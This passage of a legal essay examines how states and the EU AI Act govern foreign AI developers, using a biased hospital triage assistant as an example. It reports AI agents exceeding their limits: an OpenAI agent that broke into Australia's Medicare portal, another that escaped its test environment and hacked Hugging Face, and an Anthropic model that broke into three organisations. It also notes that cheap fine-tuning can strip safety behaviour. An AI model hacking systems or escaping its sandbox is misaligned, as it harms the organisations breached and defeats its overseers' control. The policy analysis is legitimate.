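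The English approach would be easy for an importing state to satisfy, since almost every country has some law on medical safety and discrimination. But *K.U.* shows that having relevant laws is not always enough. Finland had criminal law, yet its police and courts could not find out who had posted the advertisement. A state may choose to regulate only the hospital and not the developer, but someone subject to its law must be able to discover the fault and stop the harm.

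### The two hospitals

In variant A, where the hospital buys a service run from abroad, a court could not expect the state to inspect the developer's servers. As in *Petrović*, the state has to do only what its own sovereignty allows. It can still set contract terms on documentation and changes, require hospitals to repeat the test with matched patients every month, and give a regulator the power to suspend the service.

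If the developer rejects these terms, the hospital can buy something else or go without. A government might object that only one or two companies offer a good enough model, so strict terms would deprive patients of a useful tool. This is a serious argument about reasonableness, but it would carry more weight if the government had compared the risks before allowing the purchase than if it raised the argument only after a patient sued.

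In variant B, where the hospital runs a downloaded model, the importing state has less power over the developer than in variant A. But it can reasonably be expected to do more to protect patients, because its inspectors can test the model and have it switched off without the developer's help. Nobody else is likely to notice the fault, and the developer cannot warn a hospital it does not know is using the model.

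In both variants, the state's liability would depend partly on what the government knew and when. Suppose a doctor writes to the health ministry in March to say that patients of one ethnic group seem to wait longer. Before that letter, the main claims against the ministry fall under the framework duty and depend on whether any rule required testing and whether anyone enforced it. Once the letter arrives, the ministry has to investigate. If a test in May confirms the bias and the ministry does nothing until September, patients harmed over the summer have by far the strongest claims. The ministry could not defend itself by saying that the faulty training took place in California.

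### An agent that nobody in Australia had bought

The hospital chose its assistant, but in June 2026 a model affected Australia although no one there had bought, downloaded or used it. The American company OpenAI was using an internal AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, to research medical spending. The agent ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline beginning on 19 June, based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

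OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. OpenAI informed the government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, by emailing an address that takes security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, first saw the email almost 36 hours later. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email.

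Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). That early report dates the breach to 18 July, but the tabled documents and later coverage put it in June. The portal held aggregate figures on health spending, and the government said the agent had accessed no personal information, so probably no Australian could complain of a human-rights violation.

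The portal could easily have held patient records, and Australia's duty to protect would then have applied, because the patients would have been on Australian territory and the records in a government system. Australia is outside the European Convention but has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects privacy. In a comparable domestic case, *I v. Finland* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights found a breach of Article 8 because a public hospital had not adequately protected a nurse's medical records from her colleagues. A government must secure its own databases whether the intruder is an employee, a criminal or a foreign company's agent.

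The difficult question in such a case would be whether the government knew, or ought to have known, about the breach. It did not know until September, so it could not have responded before then. Its position on whether it ought to have known is weaker. Its inquiry set out to examine why the security agencies had failed to detect the intrusion, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles conceded that the data had not been behind "a particularly high fence". The government could carry out part of the remedy without OpenAI. It closed the portal and moved its data to more secure systems, and CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports that it ordered departments to review their outdated computer systems urgently.

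Weeks passed between OpenAI's internal record and its email, and Australia seems to have had no rule that clearly required the company to report sooner. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) reported in September that new laws, starting in 2027, might make such reports mandatory. In November the government announced an AI safety regulator. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the regulator would be able to impose significant penalties on companies that break safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents "rapidly".

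Officials also proposed a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop a model they developed from causing harm. This resembles the *Osman* test but applies to the company instead of the state. Unlike most of the measures available in the hospital example, the offence would target the developer directly, which makes sense when there is no deployer to regulate. Albanese did not answer directly when asked in November whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law.

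## Must a developer's home state prevent harm abroad?

A developer's home state is usually best placed to prevent harm, so it matters whether that state owes any duty to the people in other countries who would suffer it. Australia could secure its own portal, but only the United States could have sent inspectors to OpenAI before the agent ran.

Under the European Court of Human Rights' case law, a developer's home state almost never has a duty to prevent harm abroad. Several UN committees and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights take a wider view, but in documents that do not bind states. Neither court has jurisdiction over the United States or China, the main home states of AI developers, and the United States rejects the committees' view.

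### The European Court: control over the person

In April 1999 NATO missiles hit the headquarters of Serbian state television in Belgrade and killed sixteen people. Relatives of the dead complained to the European Court of Human Rights against the NATO members that had ratified the European Convention. In *Banković and Others v. Belgium and Others* (2001) the Court refused to hear the case because it considered jurisdiction essentially territorial. The judges reasoned that if causing harm were enough, anyone in the world injured by a state's act would come within its jurisdiction. They also rejected the idea that a state might owe people abroad only the rights it was able to secure.

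The Court relaxed this ten years later in *Al-Skeini and Others v The United Kingdom* (2011), which concerned Iraqis who died in Basra in 2003 during the British occupation. The Court held that jurisdiction was still "primarily territorial", but that Britain had taken responsibility for security in the area and so had authority over the civilians its soldiers killed in security operations. A state in that position must secure the rights relevant to the person's situation, even if it cannot secure every right in the treaty.

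The territorial rule now has two main exceptions. A state has jurisdiction over foreign land that it effectively controls. The European Court of Human Rights' *Extra-territorial jurisdiction* factsheet gives Turkey's control of northern Cyprus as an example. A state also has jurisdiction over a person abroad whom its agents hold in custody, beat or shoot. Selling software to a foreign hospital resembles neither situation. In *Extraterritorial Application of the European Convention on Human Rights*, Salinas Alcega (2024) attributes much of the case law's apparent incoherence to the political sensitivity of the cases.

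The Court treated *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (2023) as a territorial case even though one applicant lived in the United States and the other in Germany. Both suspected that British intelligence had intercepted their communications. Privacy International's *Judgment says that UK cannot digitally spy on people outside its borders* recounts that the tribunal that hears complaints about British surveillance refused to investigate because they lived outside the country. The Court found that the interference and the injury to privacy took place where the agencies intercepted, searched and used the messages, which was in Britain.

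### Why the Court refused the young Portuguese

The applicants in *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024) asked the European Court of Human Rights for something much closer to what a patient would need. They lived in Portugal and argued that other European states controlled their "Convention interests", such as their lives and health, by failing to limit emissions at home. The court accepted that states ultimately control the emissions produced on their territory, and that these have some causal relationship with harm elsewhere. It still dismissed the complaints against every state except Portugal without reaching the merits, and dismissed the complaint against Portugal because the applicants had not first used the Portuguese courts.

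The main reason was that jurisdiction abroad requires control over the person, not over the person's interests. Being able to take a decision that would help isn't enough. The Court had already held that when France refused relatives' requests to bring home French women and children from Syrian camps, the refusal did not place their ill-treatment there within French jurisdiction.

The judges also worried that almost anyone affected by climate change could have brought a claim against any party to the Convention, and that states could not have foreseen what they owed or to whom. The Court saw no gap in protection, since each state remains answerable to people on its own territory.

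One critic on Verfassungsblog, a website for legal scholars, finds it odd that a state can control the source of a harm, and be responsible for the harmful conduct under general international law, yet owe the victims nothing under the Convention because it does not control them.

### The wider readings

The critics' strongest textual support is the economic and social covenant, which refers to international assistance and co-operation and, unlike the European Convention, has no clause limiting its general obligations to people within a state's jurisdiction. In General Comment 24 (2017), the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights concluded that states must take reasonable steps to prevent and redress violations abroad by companies they can control, especially where victims have no effective remedy in their own country. A state may be in breach if the harm was reasonably foreseeable,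 even if the state did not foresee it. Tiruneh, in *Providing Remedy for Corporate Human Rights Abuses Committed Abroad*, finds that the Committee increasingly recognises a home state's duty to provide a remedy, but that the duty remains contentious, particularly under treaties with a jurisdiction clause.

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is one of those treaties. The UN Human Rights Committee nevertheless requires states, in paragraph 22 of General Comment 36, to regulate activities on their territory that have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable" impact on the right to life of people elsewhere, expressly including the activities of companies based there. On this approach, a state's jurisdiction covers everyone over whose "enjoyment of the right to life" it has power or effective control. Northeastern University's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance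 on Right to Life* (2018) observes that the usual test is control over the person. The European Court rejected almost exactly the Committee's approach six years later.

The UN Human Rights Committee had considered a state's responsibility for companies' conduct abroad in *Yassin v. Canada* (Communication No. 2285/2013, 2017). Residents of Bil'in, a Palestinian village in the West Bank, complained about two companies registered in Quebec that were building homes in an Israeli settlement on the village's land. The Quebec courts had declined to hear the villagers' claim because they thought another forum more suitable. The Committee accepted that a state may have to ensure that companies under its jurisdiction do not impair rights abroad. But it declared the complaint inadmissible because the villagers had not sufficiently shown the link between Canada's obligations, the companies' actions and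 the harm.

Canada's connection to the companies was thin, since one person with an address in Israel served as president and secretary of both. A large AI developer usually has its headquarters, engineers and management in its home state, so a complaint about one would involve a much stronger connection. In a separate opinion, two Committee members suggested a useful test based on whether the state had an effective capacity to regulate the company and whether it actually knew about the activities and their consequences.

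The Inter-American Court reached a similar position on environmental damage in Advisory Opinion 23/17 (2017). If an activity on a state's territory causes harm across the border, the victims fall within that state's jurisdiction, because it controls the activity and can stop it. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child adopted this test in *Sacchi and Others v. Argentina* (2021), a complaint about climate change by sixteen children, and added that the state must have been able to reasonably foresee the harm. The Committee still rejected the complaint because the children had not first tried the national courts.

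The *Maastricht Principles* (2011), a statement by international-law experts on states' duties regarding economic, social and cultural rights, are more specific about companies. Under them, a state should regulate a company if the company or its parent is registered, has its centre of activity or does substantial business there. A developer could not escape its home state's supervision by selling through a foreign subsidiary. The principles are not binding, and they reflect the experts' view of the law, which many governments would dispute.

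In *Duarte Agostinho*, the European Court considered the opinions from the Inter-American Court and the children's committee. It said that both relied on a "different notion of jurisdiction", which its own case law had never recognised, and that other bodies' interpretations did not bind it.

### A British developer and a foreign patient

Suppose the company behind the triage assistant is British. The United Kingdom has ratified the European Convention, both covenants and the children's convention, so it faces both the narrow and the wide readings.

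A patient abroad who waited too long because of a wrong ranking would probably lose in the European Court. Her lawyers could argue that her harm is easier to trace than harm from climate change, which the Court stressed is hard to link to particular emissions. When the hospital buys the service directly from the developer (variant A), there is one model, one contract and a log of every ranking. But the Court also requires control over the person outside climate cases. A popular model may also affect people in every country, which again raises the worry about how far a state's obligations would extend.

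She might do better if she complained about her medical notes. In variant A the hospital sends them to the developer's servers. If the developer misuses them on servers in Britain, the injury to her privacy arguably happens there, as in *Wieder*. That case concerned a state's own intelligence services, so the Court would have to extend its reasoning to Britain's duty to protect people from a private company. She couldn't make this argument in variant B, because the notes never leave the hospital.

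If a patient died and the British police opened a criminal investigation, the Court's case law might also allow her relatives to complain that the investigation was inadequate, but this would not oblige Britain to prevent further deaths.

Under General Comment 36, Britain would have to do more in variant A. Ethnic bias in triage software is a known and potentially fatal risk, so reasonable care might require a law that makes developers test for it and warn foreign customers about faults.

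The argument is weaker in variant B, where the developer publishes a general-purpose model and a hospital it has never heard of decides to use the model for triage. The impact is hardly "direct", though it might still be foreseeable if the developer advertised the model for medical use or knew of a serious fault when it released the weights.

Export bans face a reasonable objection. A country with few doctors might prefer a mediocre triage tool to none, and a British regulator who blocked the export would be making that choice for it. A duty to disclose known faults avoids this objection because it would leave the decision with the importing state, and it would also help that state fulfil its own duty to its residents. Disclosure is the most defensible part of the wide reading, though being defensible does not make it law.

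### What the United States and China have accepted

The two main home states have ratified nearly opposite halves of the UN system.

| Treaty | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Civil and political covenant | Signed 1977, ratified 1992 | Signed 1998, not ratified |
| Economic and social covenant | Signed 1977, not ratified | Signed 1997, ratified 2001 |
| Convention on the Rights of the Child | Signed 1995, not ratified | Ratified 1992 |
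| Convention against racial discrimination | Ratified 1994 | Acceded 1981 |
| American Convention on Human Rights | Signed 1977, not ratified | Not open to China |

Of the two countries, General Comment 36 therefore concerns only the United States, while General Comment 24 and *Sacchi* concern only China. Neither country has accepted the procedures that let individuals complain to these committees, so a patient could not bring a case like *Yassin* against either.

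The United States also argues that the civil and political covenant does not protect people outside a state's territory. Article 2 requires a state to secure the covenant's rights to everyone "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction", and since 1995 the US government has told the Human Rights Committee that a person must meet both conditions. It can point to the drafting history, because the United States proposed the reference to territory, partly to avoid having to legislate for the countries it then occupied.

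The Committee treats the two conditions as alternatives, so people under a state's effective control are covered wherever they are. In its 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the West Bank, the International Court of Justice also found that the covenant applies when a state exercises jurisdiction outside its territory. Harold Koh, then the State Department's chief lawyer, advised in 2010 that the strict American reading was not the best one, but the government kept to it.

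Even if it conceded this point, the patient would not necessarily benefit. Unlike soldiers who detain someone abroad, a company that sells software does not exercise control over her, so she would still need the much wider reading in General Comment 36.

The Human Rights Committee has also raised that reading with other governments. Just Security's *Has the Human Rights Committee Extended its Reach?* detected a broader idea of jurisdiction in the Committee's reviews of countries including Canada, France and the United Kingdom, but noted that the Committee had not clearly explained the idea.

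The racial discrimination convention deserves more attention because it binds both home states and the triage assistant discriminates by ethnic group. Article 2 requires each party to end racial discrimination by "any persons, group or organization" and does not mention territory. In 2008, the committee that monitors the convention asked the United States to prevent companies registered there from harming indigenous peoples' rights abroad. But the United States ratified the convention with a reservation that it accepts no obligation to regulate private conduct beyond what its own constitution and laws require. China made no such reservation, but it could still argue that the convention does not cover what its companies do in other countries.

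China is more open to challenge under the economic and social covenant, because that covenant protects the right to health. In 2014 the economic and social committee criticised China for doing too little to ensure that its companies respected covenant rights abroad. China's main rules on chatbots and similar systems, the 2023 interim measures on generative AI, cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not apply to a Chinese developer that serves only foreign customers.

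### The White House accord

American AI policy treats other countries mainly as customers. At a February 2026 summit in India, the US delegation promoted American AI exports and "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

The main American measure on the developers themselves is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page document on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

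1. Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses them.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

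The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that the companies should police themselves.

On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on deadlines, according to a White House statement reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting on its compliance. The statement, as reported, set no penalty for missing a deadline.

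People abroad could benefit indirectly. Controls that stop an agent from breaking into other people's computers protect Australians as much as Americans, and the accord's wording on hacking followed several such incidents, including the Medicare breach. In October the federal task force overseeing this work also told the companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But none of the four layers requires a company to warn a foreign government or lets a foreign regulator see an audit. Mascellino's list of risks does not include ethnic bias in a triage assistant.

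An importing state could still use the audits. Its hospitals could refuse to buy from a developer that will not show them the auditor's findings. A large health service might well obtain the findings this way, but a small country with one hospital contract probably would not.

The US government may know considerably more about frontier models than foreign buyers do. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from an advocacy group and its allies, asked Trump to publish the framework behind an executive order of 2 June, under which the government gets priority access to frontier models through a confidential process. Under the test proposed in *Yassin*, such access would strengthen a claim against the home state, because the state could not deny knowing about a fault its reviewers had found. The American reading of the covenant, however, rules out such a claim.

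### The Manchester Compact

Britain's plan is more international. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI. Burnham wants the G20, a group of major economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

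- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The guardrail on openness could help people abroad most, if "governments" includes foreign ones. A shared rule on prompt reporting would have given Australia grounds to complain about OpenAI's delay after the Medicare breach. The independent checks could also help a health ministry that has no experts of its own. Britain has already offered other countries the expertise of its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in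 Miami.

None of this would give the patient a right. The G20 normally issues political declarations, which states do not ratify, and it has no court or complaints body. Most importing states are not members in their own right. Britain is also delaying a dedicated AI law because the government wants international agreement first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain would not need anyone else's consent to pass a law requiring developers to warn foreign customers.

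Agreement will be difficult. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. Trump had already rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). G20 members, including China, have endorsed a non-binding American framework that favours light regulation and discourages new regulatory agencies.

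A compact that both the United States and China accept will therefore probably be vague about what a developer owes to foreigners. A smaller group led by Britain could ask for more, but its rules would cover developers in those two countries only if they chose to comply.

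## How does the EU AI Act bind developers outside the EU?

The EU AI Act binds a foreign developer that supplies an AI system or model in the EU, and sometimes one that runs its system abroad while people in the EU use the results. It is the best example of a treaty duty becoming a company's duty, because the EU's declaration under the AI convention names the Act as how it deals with private companies. But the EU adopted the Act in 2024, two years before it ratified the convention, and the two don't match on every point.

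The Act applies directly in all 27 member states, without needing national statutes. It has separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose AI models. A system is a finished tool, such as the triage assistant, while a general-purpose model can do many tasks and other firms can build it into their systems. The "provider" of either is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A foreign company can be the provider of a model, a system or both.

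### Rules at home about work done abroad

The AI Act usually applies because of something that happens in the EU, so it seldom depends on the effects doctrine or on the freedom that the *Lotus* judgment left states to deal at home with acts committed abroad.

The legal scholar Joanne Scott described this technique in *Extraterritoriality and Territorial Extension in EU Law* (2014). Scott calls a rule extraterritorial if it applies to someone with no relevant territorial connection to the state making it. With "territorial extension", a connection such as a sale or a landing triggers the rule, but compliance depends on what happened abroad. Supplying a model in the EU triggers the AI Act, and the developer must then account for how it trained and tested the model in California or Hangzhou.

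The EU tried the same thing with aircraft. From 2012 its emissions-trading law covered flights using EU airports and counted emissions from the whole journey, including the part over the ocean. American airlines had challenged the law, but the EU's Court of Justice upheld it in December 2011, partly because the aircraft were physically at EU airports and the airlines had chosen to fly there. But the United States, China and India objected so strongly that the EU suspended the rule for intercontinental flights.

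Critics of territorial extension object that it subjects companies to laws made by legislators whom people in their home countries did not elect. Every exporter faces this, but a toy maker can make a separate batch to meet European standards, while an AI developer usually trains one model for the whole world. Testing that the EU requires may therefore change the model that people in Brazil use. If many countries extended their laws this way, a small developer could also face dozens of overlapping demands. Scott notes that the EU uses territorial extension partly to influence other countries' laws, and some critics would regard that influence as the problem.

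These objections are weak when a company signs a contract with a Spanish hospital, since it could have declined the business. They are stronger when the company only posted a file on a foreign website, or sold a report that a customer later forwarded to Madrid. Trade law may separately limit what the EU can regulate.

### What counts as supplying the EU?

Article 2(1)(a) covers providers that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever the providers are located. According to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models, placing a model on the market means supplying it there for the first time "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge. This includes supplying it through an API or as a direct download.

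A developer that sells the hospital a service run from abroad (variant A) is clearly covered. In variant B, where the hospital downloads the weights, coverage depends on whether publishing them was a commercial activity. A university laboratory might argue that it wasn't, but a company that gives away one model to attract customers for another would struggle to make that argument.

Some developers try to keep their models out of the EU. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, for example, withholds rights from individuals and companies based there. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU but a local firm still builds the model into a product for sale there, that firm becomes the model's provider and must document a model it did not train. The position is less settled if the developer sold the model only outside the EU but did not clearly exclude the EU. The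 Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs a widely used website on the Act, thinks the developer could still be covered when another firm's product brings the model into the EU, but this has not yet been confirmed in practice.

Article 2(1)(c) covers foreign providers and deployers of AI systems if the system's output is used in the EU. It is aimed at companies that run their software abroad and send results, such as credit scores or X-ray readings, into the EU. Recital 22, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, justifies the rule partly as a way to prevent circumvention, but refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope (2024)* treats this difference in wording as significant. Suppose a Kenyan firm scores borrowers for a Kenyan bank, which forwards the scores to a lender in Paris without telling the firm. The firm falls within the article's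 wording but not the recital's. Recitals cannot override articles, so the firm has reason for concern, although a court could use the recital to read the article narrowly.

Another way to avoid the Act is to have a person abroad act on the AI's output and send only the decision to the EU. *Red Teaming AI Policy (2025)*, a study of such workarounds, points out that it is then debatable whether anyone in the EU is using the AI's output. For example, a foreign clinic could have a doctor sign every reading the software produces. If the doctor nearly always agrees with the software, a regulator should be sceptical.

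The table applies these rules to the four routes by which a foreign model can arrive.

| Route | Does the Act cover the foreign developer? | What the developer owes |
|---|---|---|
| Service run from abroad | Yes | Model duties; high-risk duties too from December 2027, if it sells the service for triage |
| Component in a local product | Yes, if it supplies the model to a firm in the EU; unsettled if it sold only elsewhere | Model duties, including information for the local firm, which is responsible for the finished product |
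| Downloaded weights | Probably, if it published them commercially | A copyright policy and a training summary; all the model duties if the model poses systemic risk |
| Output used locally | Yes, if the output comes from its AI system | High-risk duties from December 2027, if the use is on the Act's list; no model duties |

The Act may still affect companies outside these categories through their contracts. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) describes European customers passing on demands to firms in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt through procurement questionnaires, audit clauses and incident-notification terms. These terms do not make a supplier subject to the Act, but it may lose the customer if it can't produce the evidence the customer asks for.

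### The triage assistant as a high-risk system

The Act lists the triage of emergency patients as a high-risk use. The provider of a high-risk system must, among other things, examine its training data for bias that could lead to discrimination, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible and complete a conformity assessment before sale. These rules would help the patients most because they deal with the fault itself.

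The Act's rules for high-risk AI systems do not apply yet. The EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission proposed the delay because technical standards and assessment bodies might not be ready, as Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* A system already on sale when the rules start will largely escape them until its maker significantly changes its design, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A developer selling to a private hospital could therefore largely avoid the rules by putting its system on sale before they start and making no significant design changes afterward.

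Under Article 23, an importer must check that a foreign provider has completed the assessment, prepared the documents and appointed a representative in the EU. The importer must not sell the system if it has reason to think the system breaks the rules. An importer is a person or company in the EU that places on the market a system bearing a foreign company's name. If the hospital in variant A subscribes through a local reseller, the reseller is probably the importer, and regulators have someone in the EU to question. If the hospital subscribes directly on the developer's website, there may be no importer. Article 23 covers only high-risk systems, so it too does not apply until December 2027.

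In variant B the hospital becomes the provider, because it built a triage system from a general-purpose model and put it to use under its own name. It must therefore do the bias checks and the assessment itself. The Act sensibly moves responsibility to whoever gave the model its high-risk use, but a hospital may not know how to assess a model.

Hospitals that provide public services must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before using such a system. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is consulting until January 2027 on a template for these assessments. Uuk also reports that hospitals and other deployers will have to send the results to the national market surveillance authority, which polices products. The requirement looks much like the risk assessment in Article 16 of the AI convention, and it applies regardless of who built the model.

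### What the developer of the model owes

The duties on general-purpose models started earlier, in August 2025. Under Article 53, the provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations, have a policy on copyright, and publish a summary of its training content. A local software firm building on the model could learn from the information it receives, for instance, that nobody had tested the model on medical notes.

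Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that come from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could spread widely. Providers must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed this threshold, which can be before training starts. The provider may argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but the Commission does not accept the argument that safeguards have removed the risk.

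None of this requires the developer of an ordinary model to make sure it treats patients fairly. A bias that affects one hospital would hardly count as a systemic risk, so until December 2027 the Act entitles regulators to a good deal of information about the triage model but gives them little power over its faults. A bias in one very advanced model that affected hospitals across Europe would be more likely to fall under Article 55.

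A foreign provider must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it supplies a general-purpose model there (Article 54). Friedl (2025) notes that EU laws on data protection, online platforms and medical devices already use the same mechanism. The representative checks that the provider has completed the required documents, keeps them for ten years and responds to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. According to *Article 54 authorised representatives of providers of general purpose AI models*, the representative must resign if it suspects that the provider is breaking the rules and tell the AI Office why. The regulator therefore has a contact in the EU and may get early warning of violations, but the appointment does not give it access to the developer's assets.

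### Open weights

The Act places fewer duties on providers of open-weight models. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights, architecture and usage information does not have to prepare the technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model or appoint an authorised representative. It must still have a copyright policy, publish the training summary and co-operate with the authorities, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*.

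The exemptions apply only if the licence is free. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that a developer loses them if it charges for commercial use or collects personal data in return for access, unless it collects the data strictly for security. Many models that people call "open" would not qualify.

These exemptions disadvantage the hospital in variant B. Unlike a firm that buys access to a closed model, the hospital cannot demand an account of the model's limitations, and there may be no representative in Europe to ask. An inspector can use matched cases to find ethnic bias in a model with public weights, which supports the usual defence that anyone can test such a model. Finding out why the bias exists is much harder, because a general summary of the training content will not show which medical records led the model to rank patients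 this way.

None of these exemptions applies to a model that poses systemic risk. A Chinese or American company that publishes the weights of such a model must appoint a representative, keep full documentation and meet the safety duties in Article 55, as it would for a closed model.

#### When does a local modifier become a provider?

People who download a model often train it further on their own data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they become providers, with a provider's duties, only if the modification uses more than one-third of the computing that went into training the original model.

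For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the calculation is:

10^25 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

If the hospital fine-tunes this model on its own patient records with 10^21 operations, it does not become the model's provider. That is one ten-thousandth of the original training compute and about 1/3,300 of the threshold. A company that used 4 × 10^24 operations would become the provider, though its duties would mostly concern documenting the modification.

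Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes substitute thresholds for modifiers who don't know how much computing the original training used. If the original model poses systemic risk, the threshold is one-third of 10^25. Otherwise it is about 3.3 × 10^22, one-third of the 10^23 at which the Commission starts treating a model as general-purpose.

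The amount of computing used to change a model is a poor guide to the harm the change could cause. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that training on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, could remove the safety behaviour from one of OpenAI's commercial models. A hospital could make its assistant more biased just as cheaply. The computing test makes sense only because, from December 2027, another rule will make the hospital responsible for the triage system however little it changed the model.

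#### After the download

The Commission can require a provider to withdraw or recall a model. The developer of a closed model can comply by switching off access in the EU. If the weights are open, the developer can delete the files from its own page and ask hosting sites to do the same, but it cannot delete copies that people have already downloaded, and usually nobody has a list of those people.

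The authorities can still act against users they can find. A national authority could order the hospital to stop using the assistant, which would protect its patients from that copy once the hospital complied. The Commission could fine the developer, press it to warn users publicly, and examine its next model more closely. But another hospital may go on running the same weights for years without anyone noticing.

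The period before release therefore matters far more for open-weight models. For those with systemic risk, early notification lets the Commission ask questions while the weights are still private. The Act has no equivalent for smaller models, and a triage tool does not need a very large model.

### From questions to withdrawal

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. Christoph describes its powers as a sequence:

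1. It can demand documents and information (Article 91).
2. If these are not enough, or if its scientific advisers raise an alarm, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access that can include source code (Article 92).
3. It can require the provider to comply, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93).

Fines under Article 101 can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies to a provider that refuses to supply documents or access. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

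A patient cannot start this process herself, but she can complain to the national authority, which must take her complaint into account and can ask the Commission to use its powers. The firm that built the assistant on the foreign model can complain directly to the AI Office, and it has better evidence because it will have seen the developer's documentation.

In August the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

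In October the Commission sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. During the summer an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had broken into three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since, according to a Commission spokesperson cited in Uuk's newsletter. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

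In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) cited a Bloomberg report on 6 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It has not found that either company broke the Act.

### Does the Act cover an escaped test model?

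The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told Euronews that the Act plainly does not cover incidents in which an agent escapes, and that it is a stretch to say the developer has put that agent into service. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could do so if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises both positions.

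Scannell has the better reading of Article 2 on this point. The article's triggers are supply in the EU, establishment there and use of a system's output there, but not harm to someone there. International law would probably have allowed the EU to add a trigger based on effects, but the EU didn't add one. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act (2025)* argues that Article 2(1)(c) could cover a system that a foreign company uses only internally if the company shares the output in the EU. Hacking a European customer's account is hard to describe as sharing output. The provision also concerns systems, while the duties the AI Office enforces here concern models.

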